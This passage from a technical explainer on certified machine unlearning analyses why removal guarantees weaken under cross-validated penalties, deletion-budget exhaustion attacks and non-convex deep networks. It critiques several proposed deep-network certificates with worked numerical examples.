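These certificates assume that the penalty strength λ would have been the same without the deleted examples. Developers often choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the guarantee can fail when λ is chosen this way.

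In their counterexample, a developer estimates a mean and uses cross-validation to choose between no penalty and an infinite penalty, which forces the estimate to 0. Nine data points are at −0.1 and one is at 10. With no penalty, the outlier makes the estimates for the other points much worse, so cross-validation selects the infinite penalty. If the developer then deletes the outlier and keeps the same penalty, the estimate stays at 0, but cross-validation on the nine remaining points would select no penalty and give −0.1. Because squared error has constant curvature, Sekhari and colleagues' formula adds no noise to hide this difference.

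The proof shows that a leak is possible, not that it is common or large. Suriyakumar and Wilson expect similar problems when developers use the deleted examples to choose features or explore the data. As a precaution, developers can choose these settings on separate data that nobody can ask to delete. When removing harmful data, they can also choose the penalty again using only the retain set, though changing the penalty means refitting the model.

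### Exhausting the budget on purpose

A removal budget also lets attackers waste a developer's computing time. Marchant and colleagues show that users who contribute slightly altered training data and later ask for its deletion can make each removal use far more of Guo and colleagues' budget than usual, so the developer has to retrain much more often.

In one setting on the MNIST digits, the attack reduced the average number of deletions before retraining from 132 to about 8. Across four datasets of images and movement-sensor readings, it reduced that number by 67% to 94%. The initial model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the developer's own.

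The certificate still holds under this attack because the developer retrains whenever the running total exceeds the budget, but the time savings are lost. A stronger penalty or more noise would make the model less sensitive to individual examples but tends to reduce accuracy. Filtering out influential examples would also exclude some honest ones. Exact closed-form updates, such as those for linear regression, are immune to this attack because they take the same time whatever the deleted data contain.

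## Which parts of the guarantee fail without convexity

The error bound for one Newton step depends on several properties of penalised convex models, and deep networks can lack all of them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that most unlearning theory still assumes convex losses and relatively few parameters, and that the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown.

| Requirement | What it does in the convex proof | In a deep network |
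|---|---|---|
| One minimiser | Makes a zero gradient proof of exact removal | Many minimisers, some of them with identical outputs |
| Positive, invertible Hessian | Limits the step's length and turns the gradient residual into a distance | Often singular, sometimes with negative curvature |
| Slowly changing curvature | Limits the gradient left after the step | No limit that holds for all parameters |
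| Bounded gradients | Limits how far one example can pull the model | No limit that holds for all parameters |
| Training reaches zero gradient | Lets the forget set's gradient stand in for the retained loss's gradient | Training usually stops earlier |
| Result depends on the data alone | Makes the retrained model a single point | Result also depends on the starting weights and batch order |

### Flat directions

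Consider a network with one hidden neuron. It multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU), and multiplies by a second weight *a*:

$$f(x)=a\,\max(0,\,wx)$$

Multiplying *a* by any positive constant and dividing *w* by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. So each minimiser of an unpenalised loss lies on a curve of minimisers, along which the loss has no curvature.

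If every input is 1 and *w* is positive, the loss depends only on the product p = aw. Writing it as g(p), the gradient and Hessian with respect to (a, w) are

$$\nabla L=g'(p)\begin{pmatrix}w\\a\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=g''(p)\begin{pmatrix}w^2&aw\\aw&a^2\end{pmatrix}+g'(p)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

At a minimum, g′(p) = 0, so only the first matrix remains. That matrix maps (a, −w) to zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. A wider two-layer ReLU network has at least one flat direction like this for each active hidden neuron.

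Suppose we train on two examples with labels 1 and 3, using half the squared error. The best output is 2, and training might end at a = 2, w = 1. The Hessian there has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), so its determinant is zero.

This kind of flatness is fairly harmless. Rescaling doesn't change the loss on any example, so no example's gradient has a component along the flat direction. We can therefore use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in the directions where it isn't zero. When we remove the label 3, the influence function then gives a = 1.9 and w = 0.8, for an output of 1.52, while retraining would give 1. For a plain average of 1 and 3, the influence function gives 1.5 after the same removal, so nearly all of the error comes from the formula rather than the network's shape.

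A penalty of (λ/2)(a² + w²) removes the flatness by favouring equal weights, but the curvature at the minimum along the previously flat direction is only 2λ, so the inverse Hessian is very large when λ is small. In a wider network, reordering the hidden neurons changes neither the outputs nor the penalty, so many equivalent minimisers remain.

Hessians can be singular for reasons other than rescaling. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tested networks with tanh, a smooth function that doesn't allow rescaling, and their Hessians were still typically singular or nearly so. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, name non-invertible Hessians as a main obstacle to using influence functions in deep networks. They avoid the inverse by sampling parameters around the trained model and measuring how the losses on different examples vary together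 across these samples.

### Negative curvature

At a minimum of the full loss, the full loss has no negative curvature, but the retained loss can have some there because its Hessian lacks the forget set's contribution. In the ReLU example, the retained Hessian after removing the label 3 has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4). Its determinant is −5, so the retained loss has positive curvature in one direction and negative curvature in another.

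Along each principal direction of the Hessian, a Newton step moves the parameters by minus the slope divided by the curvature. The step goes downhill in directions of positive curvature and uphill in directions of negative curvature. It ends at the stationary point of the quadratic approximation, which is a saddle when the curvatures have mixed signs.

For example, suppose the retained loss is (*t*² − 1)² + *s*², with minima at *t* = 1 and *t* = −1 and a saddle at *t* = 0 (all with *s* = 0). The forget example adds 1.82*t*², which pulls *t* towards zero, and training ends at *t* = 0.3. There the retained loss has a slope of −1.092 and a curvature of −2.92 in *t*. The Newton step therefore moves *t* by −0.374, to −0.074, and a second step moves it to 0.0008, almost exactly at the saddle. Gradient descent on the retained loss from 0.3 would converge to *t* = 1.

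On the first step, the gradient residual falls from 1.09 to 0.29 while the retained loss rises from 0.83 to 0.99, so the residual doesn't reveal this failure. In a strongly convex model, a small residual means the updated model is close to the retrained one, but here it only means some stationary point may be close. A developer should at least check that the retained loss has fallen too.

The influence function moves in the right direction in this example because the full loss has positive curvature, 0.72, at the trained parameters, but it overshoots and lands at about 1.8.

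If training stops early, even the full Hessian can have negative curvature. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends adding damping and replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part that can be negative. In the ReLU example, this means dropping the matrix multiplied by g′(p). A Newton step with the true retained Hessian gives an output of 1.28, while the Gauss-Newton version with a pseudoinverse gives 1.08, closer to the correct value of 1.

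### Unlimited curvature and unfinished training

Guo and colleagues' bound requires fixed limits on the gradients and on how fast the curvature changes. The one-neuron network has neither, because each example's curvature with respect to *a* is w², which changes faster and faster as *w* grows, and its gradient also grows without limit. ReLU adds a kink where the neuron switches off, and a Newton step that carries an example across the kink can be badly wrong, as in the support vector machine example earlier. Smooth networks do have these limits within any bounded region, which is enough for a local guarantee.

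Both update formulas also assume that the gradient of the full loss is zero, so that the forget set's gradient is exactly the opposite of the retained one. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists unfinished training among three reasons that Bae and colleagues gave for the unreliability of influence functions in neural networks. (The others are that the starting weights can matter more than the data being removed, and that damping changes the objective.)

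As in ridge regression, a developer can correct the Newton step by using the actual gradient of the retained loss. But the corrected step also partly continues the training that the original run left unfinished. Retraining with the same stopping rule would also stop early, so the corrected step can move the parameters closer to a minimiser but further from those of the retrained model.

Unrolled differentiation doesn't require training to have converged, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. It calculates how a small reduction in an example's weight would have changed each training step. This means following the whole training run, so it takes much more computation than a formula that uses only the final model.

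### An accurate step towards the wrong minimum

A Newton step can also fail when the curvature is positive and training has converged. Suppose the retained loss on a single parameter *t* is

$$L_R(t)=(t^2-1)^2+0.2t$$

and the forget example adds −0.4t. The full loss is then (t² − 1)² − 0.2t. Its global minimum is at t = 1.024, and we suppose that training finds it.

At that point the retained loss has slope 0.4 and curvature 8.59, so the Newton step moves *t* by −0.4/8.59, or −0.047.

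| Point | *t* | Retained loss | Slope of retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1.024 | 0.2072 | 0.4 |
| After one Newton step | 0.978 | 0.1975 | 0.026 |
| Nearby local minimum | 0.974 | 0.1974 | 0 |
| Global minimum | −1.024 | −0.2024 | 0 |

The step covers 93% of the distance to the nearby minimum and leaves an error of 0.0035. But if retraining finds the global minimum, the updated model is 2.0 away from it. The slope after the step is 0.026 in both cases.

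An error bound for deep networks helps to locate what has gone wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, show that if the Hessian changes at a rate of at most *M*, then without damping the Newton step θ′ satisfies

$$\|\theta'-\theta_R\|\le\frac{M}{2}\,\|H_R^{-1}\|\,\|\hat\theta-\theta_R\|^2$$

Without convexity, the norm of the inverse Hessian can be arbitrarily large. In this example it is only 1/8.59, but the error bound is still large because of how much the Hessian can change between the trained and retrained models. The two models are 2.05 apart, and the Hessian changes at a rate of up to 24.6 between them, which gives a bound of 6.0. This bound is useless because leaving the model unchanged would give an error of only 2.05.

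The argument behind the bound uses only the fact that the retained gradient is zero at θ_R, so it also applies to the local minimum. That minimum is only 0.05 from the trained model, and the bound becomes 0.0036, almost exactly the true error. In a strongly convex model, the size of the forget set's gradient limits how far the retrained model can be from the trained model, but without convexity there is no guarantee that the two are close.

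### What the local theorem still guarantees

Rubinstein and Hopkins' local theorem, described earlier, still applies to non-convex losses. Suppose the retained loss has curvature of at least *c* throughout a ball around the Newton step's endpoint, and the ball's radius is larger than a/c, where *a* bounds the effect of the Hessian's change along the step. Then the loss has a local minimiser within a/c of the endpoint. The proof uses convexity only at the end, to show that this minimiser is the retrained model.

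In the two-valley example, *a* is 0.052. The curvature is at least 7.2 within 0.01 of the endpoint, so the theorem guarantees a local minimum within 0.0073 of the endpoint. Using the actual slope after the step in place of *a* reduces this bound to 0.004. The other valley doesn't affect the calculation.

Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the non-convex version as an existence result. It doesn't guarantee that any particular training algorithm would find the minimum, or that the minimum has a lower loss than other minima.

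The curvature condition is also hard to meet in a deep network. An unpenalised ReLU network with an active neuron can't meet it, because the condition must hold at the minimiser, where the Hessian is singular. With a penalty, *c* is at most 2λ in the one-neuron network, so a/c stays small only if the Hessian changes very little along the step. In a large network, a developer would have to bound the curvature from below in every direction at every point in the ball, which is far harder than computing one Newton step.

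### Why retraining may end somewhere else

Suppose gradient descent with small steps starts at t = 0 in the two-valley example. The full loss slopes down to the right there, so the original run goes to 1.024. The retained loss slopes down to the left, so retraining goes to −1.024. The forget example determined which valley the original model ended up in, and a Newton step from the final parameters can't move the model to the other valley.

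Real networks can be very sensitive to small changes early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. They copied each network partway through training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and finished training both on identical batches. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two finished networks. They call a peak in the loss along this line a barrier, and it meant that the networks were in different convex regions of the loss.

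Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks didn't reduce the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

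Leaving out a training example changes the weights starting with the first batch that would have contained it. If training makes 100 passes through the data, half the examples appear within the first 0.5% of the run. Retraining without one of them could therefore easily lead to a different minimum, even with the same starting weights and otherwise identical batches.

The nearby minimum is a more realistic target when the forget set was used only for fine-tuning, because retraining would then restart from the same pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally much more stable than training from random weights, but on two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of the language model BERT was the least stable.

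### The case for accepting the nearby minimum

Retraining a deep network has no single correct result. It may therefore be fairer to compare the distribution of updated models with the distribution of retrained models, as Triantafillou and colleagues do, than to require an updated model to match one particular retraining run.

In the two-valley example, suppose each run starts at a point drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The dividing line between the valleys is at −0.05 for the full loss and 0.05 for the retained loss.

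| Models | Right valley | Left valley |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% at 1.024 | 48% at −0.974 |
| After one Newton step | 52% at 0.978 | 48% at −1.028 |
| Retrained | 48% at 0.974 | 52% at −1.024 |

The updated models are close to the retrained ones in both valleys, and the share of runs in each valley differs by only four percentage points. If we pair runs by starting point, 96% of the updated models are close to their retrained counterparts. The other 4% start between the dividing lines and differ from theirs by about 2.

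In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument. They study how the final parameters respond to a tiny reduction in one example's weight during training, with the starting point and batches held fixed. They prove, without assuming a convex loss, that in runs that converge to a local minimum, this response approaches the influence function computed with a pseudoinverse, plus a component along the flat directions. Shifting each trained model by its influence function therefore gives an approximate sample of retrained models.

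The theorem also requires that the training steps shrink at a suitable rate, that the non-zero curvatures at the minima stay away from zero, and that training converge quickly once it gets close to the minima. The removed example's gradient must have no component along any flat direction, which is automatically true for flat directions that come from symmetries such as ReLU rescaling. If training converges to a saddle instead of a minimum, the response grows without limit.

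In a small network predicting the strength of concrete, the influence function's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of unrolled differentiation late in training. The part along the flat directions, which influence functions leave out, had almost no effect on the predictions. These results support the theorem, but the experiment compares two estimates, so it isn't direct evidence that either matches retraining.

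Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a different explanation for reports that influence functions fail to predict the effect of a single deletion. Deleting one example changes the distribution of trained models very slightly, and the randomness of training can hide this change unless researchers compare many runs.

The main gap in the argument is the step from slightly reducing an example's weight to removing the example completely. In the two-valley example, a slight reduction barely moves the dividing line, so almost every run stays in its valley. Full removal moves the line from −0.05 to 0.05, so some runs change valley. The influence function describes movement within each valley but not these changes, and the sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found suggests that they could be common in deep networks.

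When the goal is to remove harmful data, the nearby minimum is a reasonable target if retraining would often produce models that behave like it, but a poor one if the harmful examples led training into a region it would rarely reach without them. The loss on the retained examples isn't enough to tell which case applies.

### Models that fit every example

A network with enough parameters can fit every training example perfectly. When it does, it already minimises the unpenalised loss on the retained examples, so the nearest minimiser is the trained model itself, with nothing removed.

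Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that if a model fits every training example perfectly, updates based on loss gradients don't change it, apart from any noise they add. The gradients of the forget set's and retain set's losses are then both zero. The theorem covers any update that multiplies these gradients by fixed matrices and adds random noise with mean zero, including influence functions and Newton steps.

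The theorem assumes an exact fit and no penalty. In ridge regression with a tiny positive penalty, the gradients are tiny, but the inverse Hessian is correspondingly large, and the Newton step is still exact. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, no finite parameters give zero loss, so the gradients become very small but not zero.

When more than one set of parameters fits the retained data perfectly, exact removal needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero. The retained example has input (1, 1) and label 2, and the forget example has input (1, 0) and label 3. Only the parameters (3, −1) fit both examples. After removal, any two parameters that add up to 2 fit the retained example perfectly, including (3, −1).

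Block and colleagues choose the simplest model that fits the retained data. If we measure simplicity by the length of the parameter vector, that model is (1, 1) in this example. They prove that, for linear models, projecting the trained parameters onto the span of the retained inputs gives this shortest vector. The projection keeps only the part of the parameters that is a linear combination of the retained inputs. Here, projecting (3, −1) onto the direction (1, 1) gives (1, 1).

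The projection also removes evidence of the deleted example. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so training on the retained example alone would produce two equal parameters. The parameters (3, −1) fit the retained data perfectly, but because they are unequal, they show that there was another example.

Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *MUSO*, choose the perfect fit closest to the starting parameters, θ₀. This is the one that stochastic gradient descent finds in a linear model with squared error. If P_R is the projection onto the span of the retained inputs, their results imply that the retrained model is

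$$\theta_R=\theta_0+P_R(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

With θ₀ = 0, this is the projection that Block and colleagues use. If training starts at (1, 0) instead, the model fitted to both examples is still (3, −1), but the retrained model becomes (1.5, 0.5). Its prediction for the forget example is 1.5, compared with 1 from a zero start. So even in a linear model, the trained parameters and the data may not determine the retrained model, and the developer also needs the starting parameters. If the goal is to reproduce the retrained model, MUSO's rule is the right one for this kind of training.

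MUSO reaches the retrained model by changing the forget set's labels and continuing to train on all the data. Yang and colleagues derive labels that make this exact:

$$\tilde y_F=X_F\bigl(\theta_0+P_R(\hat\theta-\theta_0)\bigr)$$

These are the retrained model's predictions for the forget set, calculated without retraining. If the retrained model's parameters start at zero, the label 3 becomes 1, and further training moves the original model's parameters from (3, −1) to (1, 1).

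They tested this on MNIST digits with a linear model on random features. When they removed a full class, the average squared difference per parameter from the retrained model fell from 0.1027 to 0.0001. Giving the forget set random wrong labels, a common way to make a model forget, increased the difference slightly, to 0.1037. Both relabelled models fitted the retained data perfectly, so accuracy on that data couldn't be used to tell which one was close to the retrained model.

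Block and colleagues also prove exact results for linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity such as ReLU between them. The overall function is linear, but the loss is not convex in the separate weights. To get the smallest overall linear function, it is enough to change the first layer so that the overall function becomes its projection onto the retained inputs. For the smallest set of weights across all layers together, they give a formula that rebuilds every layer from that projected function. In the one-neuron example, where aw must equal 1 to fit the retained data, this formula selects the point a = w = 1 on the curve of equivalent models.

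Exact removal is possible in deep linear networks even though their training loss is non-convex, because the structure of the minimisers is known and the rule of choosing the smallest weights selects one of the equivalent functions. But the result matches retraining only if the training procedure follows the same rule, and gradient descent from arbitrary starting weights may not find the smallest weights.

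Block and colleagues prove a weaker result for two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation. They measure simplicity by the number of active neurons, and show how to change the output layer so that the network still fits the retained data with no more active neurons than retained examples. They don't prove that this number is the smallest possible, or that retraining would produce the same network.

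They then delete the weights of the unused neurons and argue that the resulting network contains no trace of the forget set. The theorem doesn't establish this. The remaining neurons keep weights learned from all the data, so one of them could have learned to detect something in the forget set.

Both papers use approximations for deeper networks. Yang and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as a feature map and recalculate the labels as it changes, so their proof of exactness no longer applies. Block and colleagues alternate between ordinary training on the retained data and shrinking the weights in directions that barely change the outputs on that data. They tested this on a small network trained on points from a sine curve and forget examples all labeled 1.5. After 100 passes, the median largest deviation from the sine curve was 1.07, compared with 1.85 for ordinary training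 on the retained data alone. Ordinary training tended to stay near the original model, which already fitted the retained points and so left little loss to reduce.

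## Certificates proposed for deep networks

Certifying a Newton step requires a bound on the distance between the updated model and the retrained one, and no such bound is available for deep networks by default. Zhang and colleagues obtain one by changing both the update and the training procedure, but for a typical deep network their bound is never smaller than the bound for leaving the model unchanged.

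### A damped Newton step with a limit on the weights

Zhang and colleagues average the loss over examples and add damping to the retained Hessian:

$$\theta'=\hat\theta-(H_R+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L_R(\hat\theta)$$

Here λ is the damping, not a training penalty, and the theorem requires it to be larger than the magnitude of every curvature in H_R. The damped Hessian then has positive curvature in every direction, and the norm of its inverse is 1/(λ + λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest curvature in H_R.

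Damping fixes one failure from the previous section. In the saddle example, a plain Newton step moved *t* from 0.3 to −0.074, towards the saddle. With λ = 5, the step moves *t* to 0.825, towards the minimum at 1. But damping this strong also shortens the step to less than half of the Newton step in any direction of positive curvature. In the two-valley example, λ = 10 shortens the step from −0.047 to −0.022.

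Damping limits the size of the inverse Hessian but not the distance between the original model and the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues limit that distance by requiring the weight vector to have length at most *C* in both the original training and the retraining, so the two models are at most 2*C* apart.

Inverting the Hessian of a large network takes too much memory, so they approximate the step with an algorithm called LiSSA. Starting from the gradient g = ∇L_R(θ̂), it repeats

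$$P_j=g+\Bigl(I-\frac{H_j+\lambda I}{B}\Bigr)P_{j-1}$$

where H_j is the Hessian of one randomly chosen retained example and *B* is a number larger than any damped curvature. If *P* settles down, then on average (H_R + λI)P/B = g, so P/B is the step they need. The algorithm only multiplies Hessians by vectors, which takes about as much work as computing a few gradients. On a small MNIST network it was 470 times faster than exact inversion.

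The last part is Gaussian noise, scaled by the same rule Sekhari and colleagues use. The noise on each weight has standard deviation (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ is the bound on the distance to the retrained model.

### Why the bound is no better than doing nothing

The proof follows the same lines as the convex one. Suppose the retained gradient is zero at θ_R, and write *D* for the distance between the original and retrained models. Then

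$$\theta'-\theta_R=(H_R+\lambda I)^{-1}\int_0^1\bigl[H_R+\lambda I-H_R(\theta_s)\bigr](\hat\theta-\theta_R)\,ds$$

where θ_s moves from θ̂ to θ_R as *s* goes from 0 to 1. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most *M*, the bracket has norm at most λ + MsD, which averages to λ + MD/2. Putting in D ≤ 2C gives the theorem:

$$\|\theta'-\theta_R\|\le\frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

The original model is already within 2C of the retrained one. The theorem improves on that only if MC + λ is less than λ + λ_min, which requires the smallest curvature, λ_min, to exceed MC. In a deep network λ_min is usually zero or negative, and the bound is then at least 2C for any damping λ. As λ increases, the bound falls towards 2C because the update shrinks towards zero.

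Zhang and colleagues recommend more damping to tighten the bound. More damping does tighten it when λ_min < MC, where the bound is already worse than 2C, but loosens it when λ_min > MC. The condition λ_min > MC also requires the retained loss to be convex everywhere within a distance *C* of the trained model, so the theorem helps only where the loss is convex over a large region.

For the two-valley example with C = 1.1, the Hessian changes at a rate of up to 26.4. With λ = 10, the bound is 4.6 after the update, compared with 2.2 without it. The actual distance to the global minimum falls from 2.05 to 2.03.

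A developer could therefore get the same certificate with less noise by skipping the Newton step and adding noise to the original weights. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure as a simple baseline called "output perturbation".

The proof allows for any two models of length up to *C*, so the bound is the same for one deletion as for 10,000. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an advantage when requests arrive one after another. The convex theorems, by contrast, are useful because deleting a smaller share of the data gives a smaller bound.

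### When the weight limit binds

The proof also requires the retained gradient to be zero at the retrained model. This can fail when the weight limit binds, because training then stops at the limit even though the loss would keep decreasing beyond it.

Suppose the retained loss is ½(t − 20)², the forget set has the same loss, and C = 2. The original and retrained models are both at t = 2, where the slope is −18. With λ = 2, the damped step moves the model to 8, an error of 6. The theorem bounds this error by 2.67, so it is false as stated.

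A later proposition in the same paper allows a gradient of length up to *G* at both models and adds terms to account for it, so the bound holds in this example. But its proof still replaces the retained gradient with a multiple of the forget set's gradient, and the two are equal only if the gradient of the full loss is zero. Computing the retained gradient directly would avoid the problem but require a pass through the retained data.

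The limit probably did constrain the weights in their experiments. For AllCNN, a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, they set C = 20. Without the limit, the weights of the updated and retrained networks were about 46.7 apart, even with so much damping that the update hardly moved the weights. Two weight vectors of length 20 or less can't be more than 40 apart, so at least one of the two networks would have exceeded the limit.

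### The reported bounds and errors

Zhang and colleagues report the bound and the measured distance to the retrained network for five levels of damping on AllCNN:

| Damping λ | Bound | Measured distance | Measured distance, no weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.2 | 46.7 |

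The bound falls by a factor of 800, but never below 40, which is 2C. The measured distance hardly changes. At λ = 10,000 the update is tiny, so 26.2 is roughly the distance between the original and retrained networks. With less damping, the update is larger and the distance goes up slightly. These numbers show no sign that the update moved the weights towards the retrained network.

This distance may reflect the choice of measure more than the quality of the update. Two unrelated weight vectors of length 20 would typically be about 28 apart, so retraining seems to have produced quite different weights. The two networks may still behave alike, but the certificate depends on the distance between their weights, so the noise has to mask that whole distance.

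The bounds in the table also use an outdated formula. Approximate inversion adds a second term to the bound, which Zhang and colleagues later corrected by multiplying part of it by λ + L, where *L* limits how fast each example's gradient can change. They say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions. With their constants, L = 1 and C = 20, the corrected term alone exceeds 640 at every level of damping. All five printed bounds fit the original formula with a smallest curvature of 0.1, so the table can't have been recomputed.

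Zhang and colleagues set the constants *L* and *M* to 1 instead of measuring them, because finding the true limits for a network can be intractable. They say that this makes the reported certification level imprecise. *L* must be at least as large as any curvature, and they measured a largest curvature of about 12 on the MNIST network, so 1 is too small there. If the true constants are larger than the chosen ones, the real ε is larger than the reported one.

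### What the privacy budgets permit

With a bound of 43.8, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 98 for every weight. The network's whole weight vector has length at most 20, so adding this noise would make the network useless.

Zhang and colleagues instead choose a noise level that preserves accuracy and then work out which certificate it supports. In one experiment on MNIST they hold ε at 1,000 and vary δ, and in another they hold δ at 0.1 and vary ε. Across their experiments, they report ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1.

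At ε = 1,000, the factor e^ε in the definition of certified removal has 435 digits, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. With Gaussian noise and δ = 0.1, it allows the updated and retrained models to be about 43 standard deviations of noise apart, far enough for an investigator to distinguish them almost every time. The value δ = 0.1 is also loose by itself, since a procedure that released the original model in one run out of ten and retrained in the other nine would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0.

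Even these budgets look too low. For AllCNN, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and with the smallest bound in the table, the formula gives ε of about 98,000 at δ = 0.1. The formula is also meant for ε below 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that larger values need more noise than it gives. At ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the exact condition they cite requires about ten times as much noise as the formula.

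They defend the method by arguing that it does well in practice even with a loose budget. They removed 1,000 random training images from each of three networks in less than a tenth of the time retraining took. On MNIST, the update lowered accuracy on the forget set from 98.3% to 97.6%, compared with 97.2% for retraining. An attack that tries to infer which examples were in the training data did about equally well against the updated and retrained networks. On CIFAR-10, however, the update lowered accuracy on the forget set only from 88.0% to 87.8%, while retraining gave 82.7%.

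These are reasonable tests of whether a method is useful, but uncertified methods rely on the same kind of evidence, and the certificate adds nothing to it at these values of ε.

### Several smaller steps

Those tests used random forget sets, but harmful examples usually aren't a random sample, and removing them can change the distribution of the remaining data. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that one Newton step works badly in this case because the retrained model is further from the original model.

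One approach uses a trust-region method, a standard technique in optimisation. It takes several damped Newton steps and limits the length of each one. After each step, it compares the actual fall in the loss with the fall that the quadratic approximation predicted. If the actual fall is too small by comparison, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one.

On CIFAR-10 with a biased forget set, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 73.6 after their update and 76.8 after retraining, a gap of 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues' method left a gap of 9.3 points, but this was measured against a different retrained network, which scored 78.4. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.4 and 4.2 points, respectively.

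This method's certificate assumes convexity in a different form. Guo and Cao add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the retained loss and assume that the sum's curvature is at least some μ > 0 throughout the region the steps cover. They prove that each accepted step then shrinks the distance to the minimiser by a constant factor. The proof applies strong convexity between the current point and the minimiser, so the minimiser must also be in the convex region.

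It is also the minimiser of the penalised loss, which may not be what retraining would produce. In the two-valley example, λ = 5 makes the loss strongly convex, with its only minimum at −0.18, whereas the retained loss has minima at 0.974 and −1.024. Repeated steps would converge reliably to a model that retraining would not reach unless it used the same large penalty.

### Following each example through training

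Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid inverting a Hessian by estimating each example's effect over the whole training run. They imagine two runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, one of which leaves out example *u*. If v_t is the difference between the two runs' weights after *t* steps, then approximately

$$v_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,v_t+\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell_u(\theta_t)$$

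where η is the step size, *b* is the batch size and H_t is the batch's average Hessian. The last term appears only when *u* is in the batch. This is the unrolled differentiation of the previous section, done in advance for every training example. The developer stores the final vector for each one, and removing an example means adding its vector to the weights and then adding noise. To remove several examples, the developer adds up their vectors.

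The method estimates the result of retraining with the same random choices, rather than a nearby minimum, but the estimate is still linear. In the averaging example from the first section, with a fixed step size, the stored vector for the number 10 approaches −1.5. This gives an estimate of 2.5, the same as the influence function's, while the correct value is 2.

Qiao and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to ρ^T for *T* training steps, where ρ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two runs. They say the bound covers non-convex losses because the method requires no matrix inversion. But strong convexity is what makes ρ less than 1 and the bound tiny. Along a flat direction ρ is 1, and negative curvature makes it greater than 1. If ρ is 1.01, a thousand steps multiply the bound by about 21,000. The theorem also assumes that the step size shrinks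 by a fixed factor after every batch, which limits how far training can move the weights, however long it runs.

Their main network test of the certificate used a convolutional model with 21,840 weights, trained on MNIST digits, at ε = 100 and δ = 0.1. By the same calculation as before, these settings allow the two models to be about 13 standard deviations of noise apart. They removed 20% of the data one example at a time. Accuracy was then 91.5%, compared with 93.75% for retraining and 83.5% for Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method. The removals took 0.03 seconds in total, after about nine minutes of preparation.

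Without noise, the method also predicted the effect of removal fairly well. When 30% of the data was removed, its predicted changes in loss on the forget set had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, while the predictions from the Newton step and the influence function were far off.

Storage limits how far the method can scale. The stored vectors took 0.08 gigabytes, enough for about 1,000 examples in single precision. The full MNIST training set would need about 5 gigabytes, and a million training examples on a network with a billion weights would need 4 million gigabytes. The developer also has to save the intermediate weights during training, so the method can't be used on a network already trained without saving them. Because the stored vectors contain information about the examples, Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion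 request.

### Linearised networks

An older approach changes the model so that the convex theory applies. Near some fixed weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

If the developer deploys the right-hand side instead of the network, and trains it with squared error and a penalty, the result is a ridge regression whose inputs are the network's gradients at θ₀. Golatkar and colleagues did this in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2021), training the underlying network on core data that nobody would ask to delete and fitting the linearised part to the rest.

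As with frozen features, the guarantee requires that θ₀ did not come from removable data, and it applies only to the linearised model. In the one-neuron example from the previous section, with a = 2 and w = 1, removing the label 3 from the linearised model gives the correct output of exactly 1. Using the same weights in the real network gives 1.08. The linear model also has one input per network weight, so its Hessian is as large as the network's. This makes the exact formulas impractical, and the developer has to solve for the update iteratively.

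In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2023), Warnecke and colleagues correct training examples as well as deleting them, using the difference between the loss gradients on the corrected and original versions. This suits mislabelled data, where the developer wants to keep the input and change the label. They prove certified removal for strongly convex losses, but say that the guarantee does not extend beyond these losses, and they rely on experiments for deep networks.

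### Noisy fine-tuning

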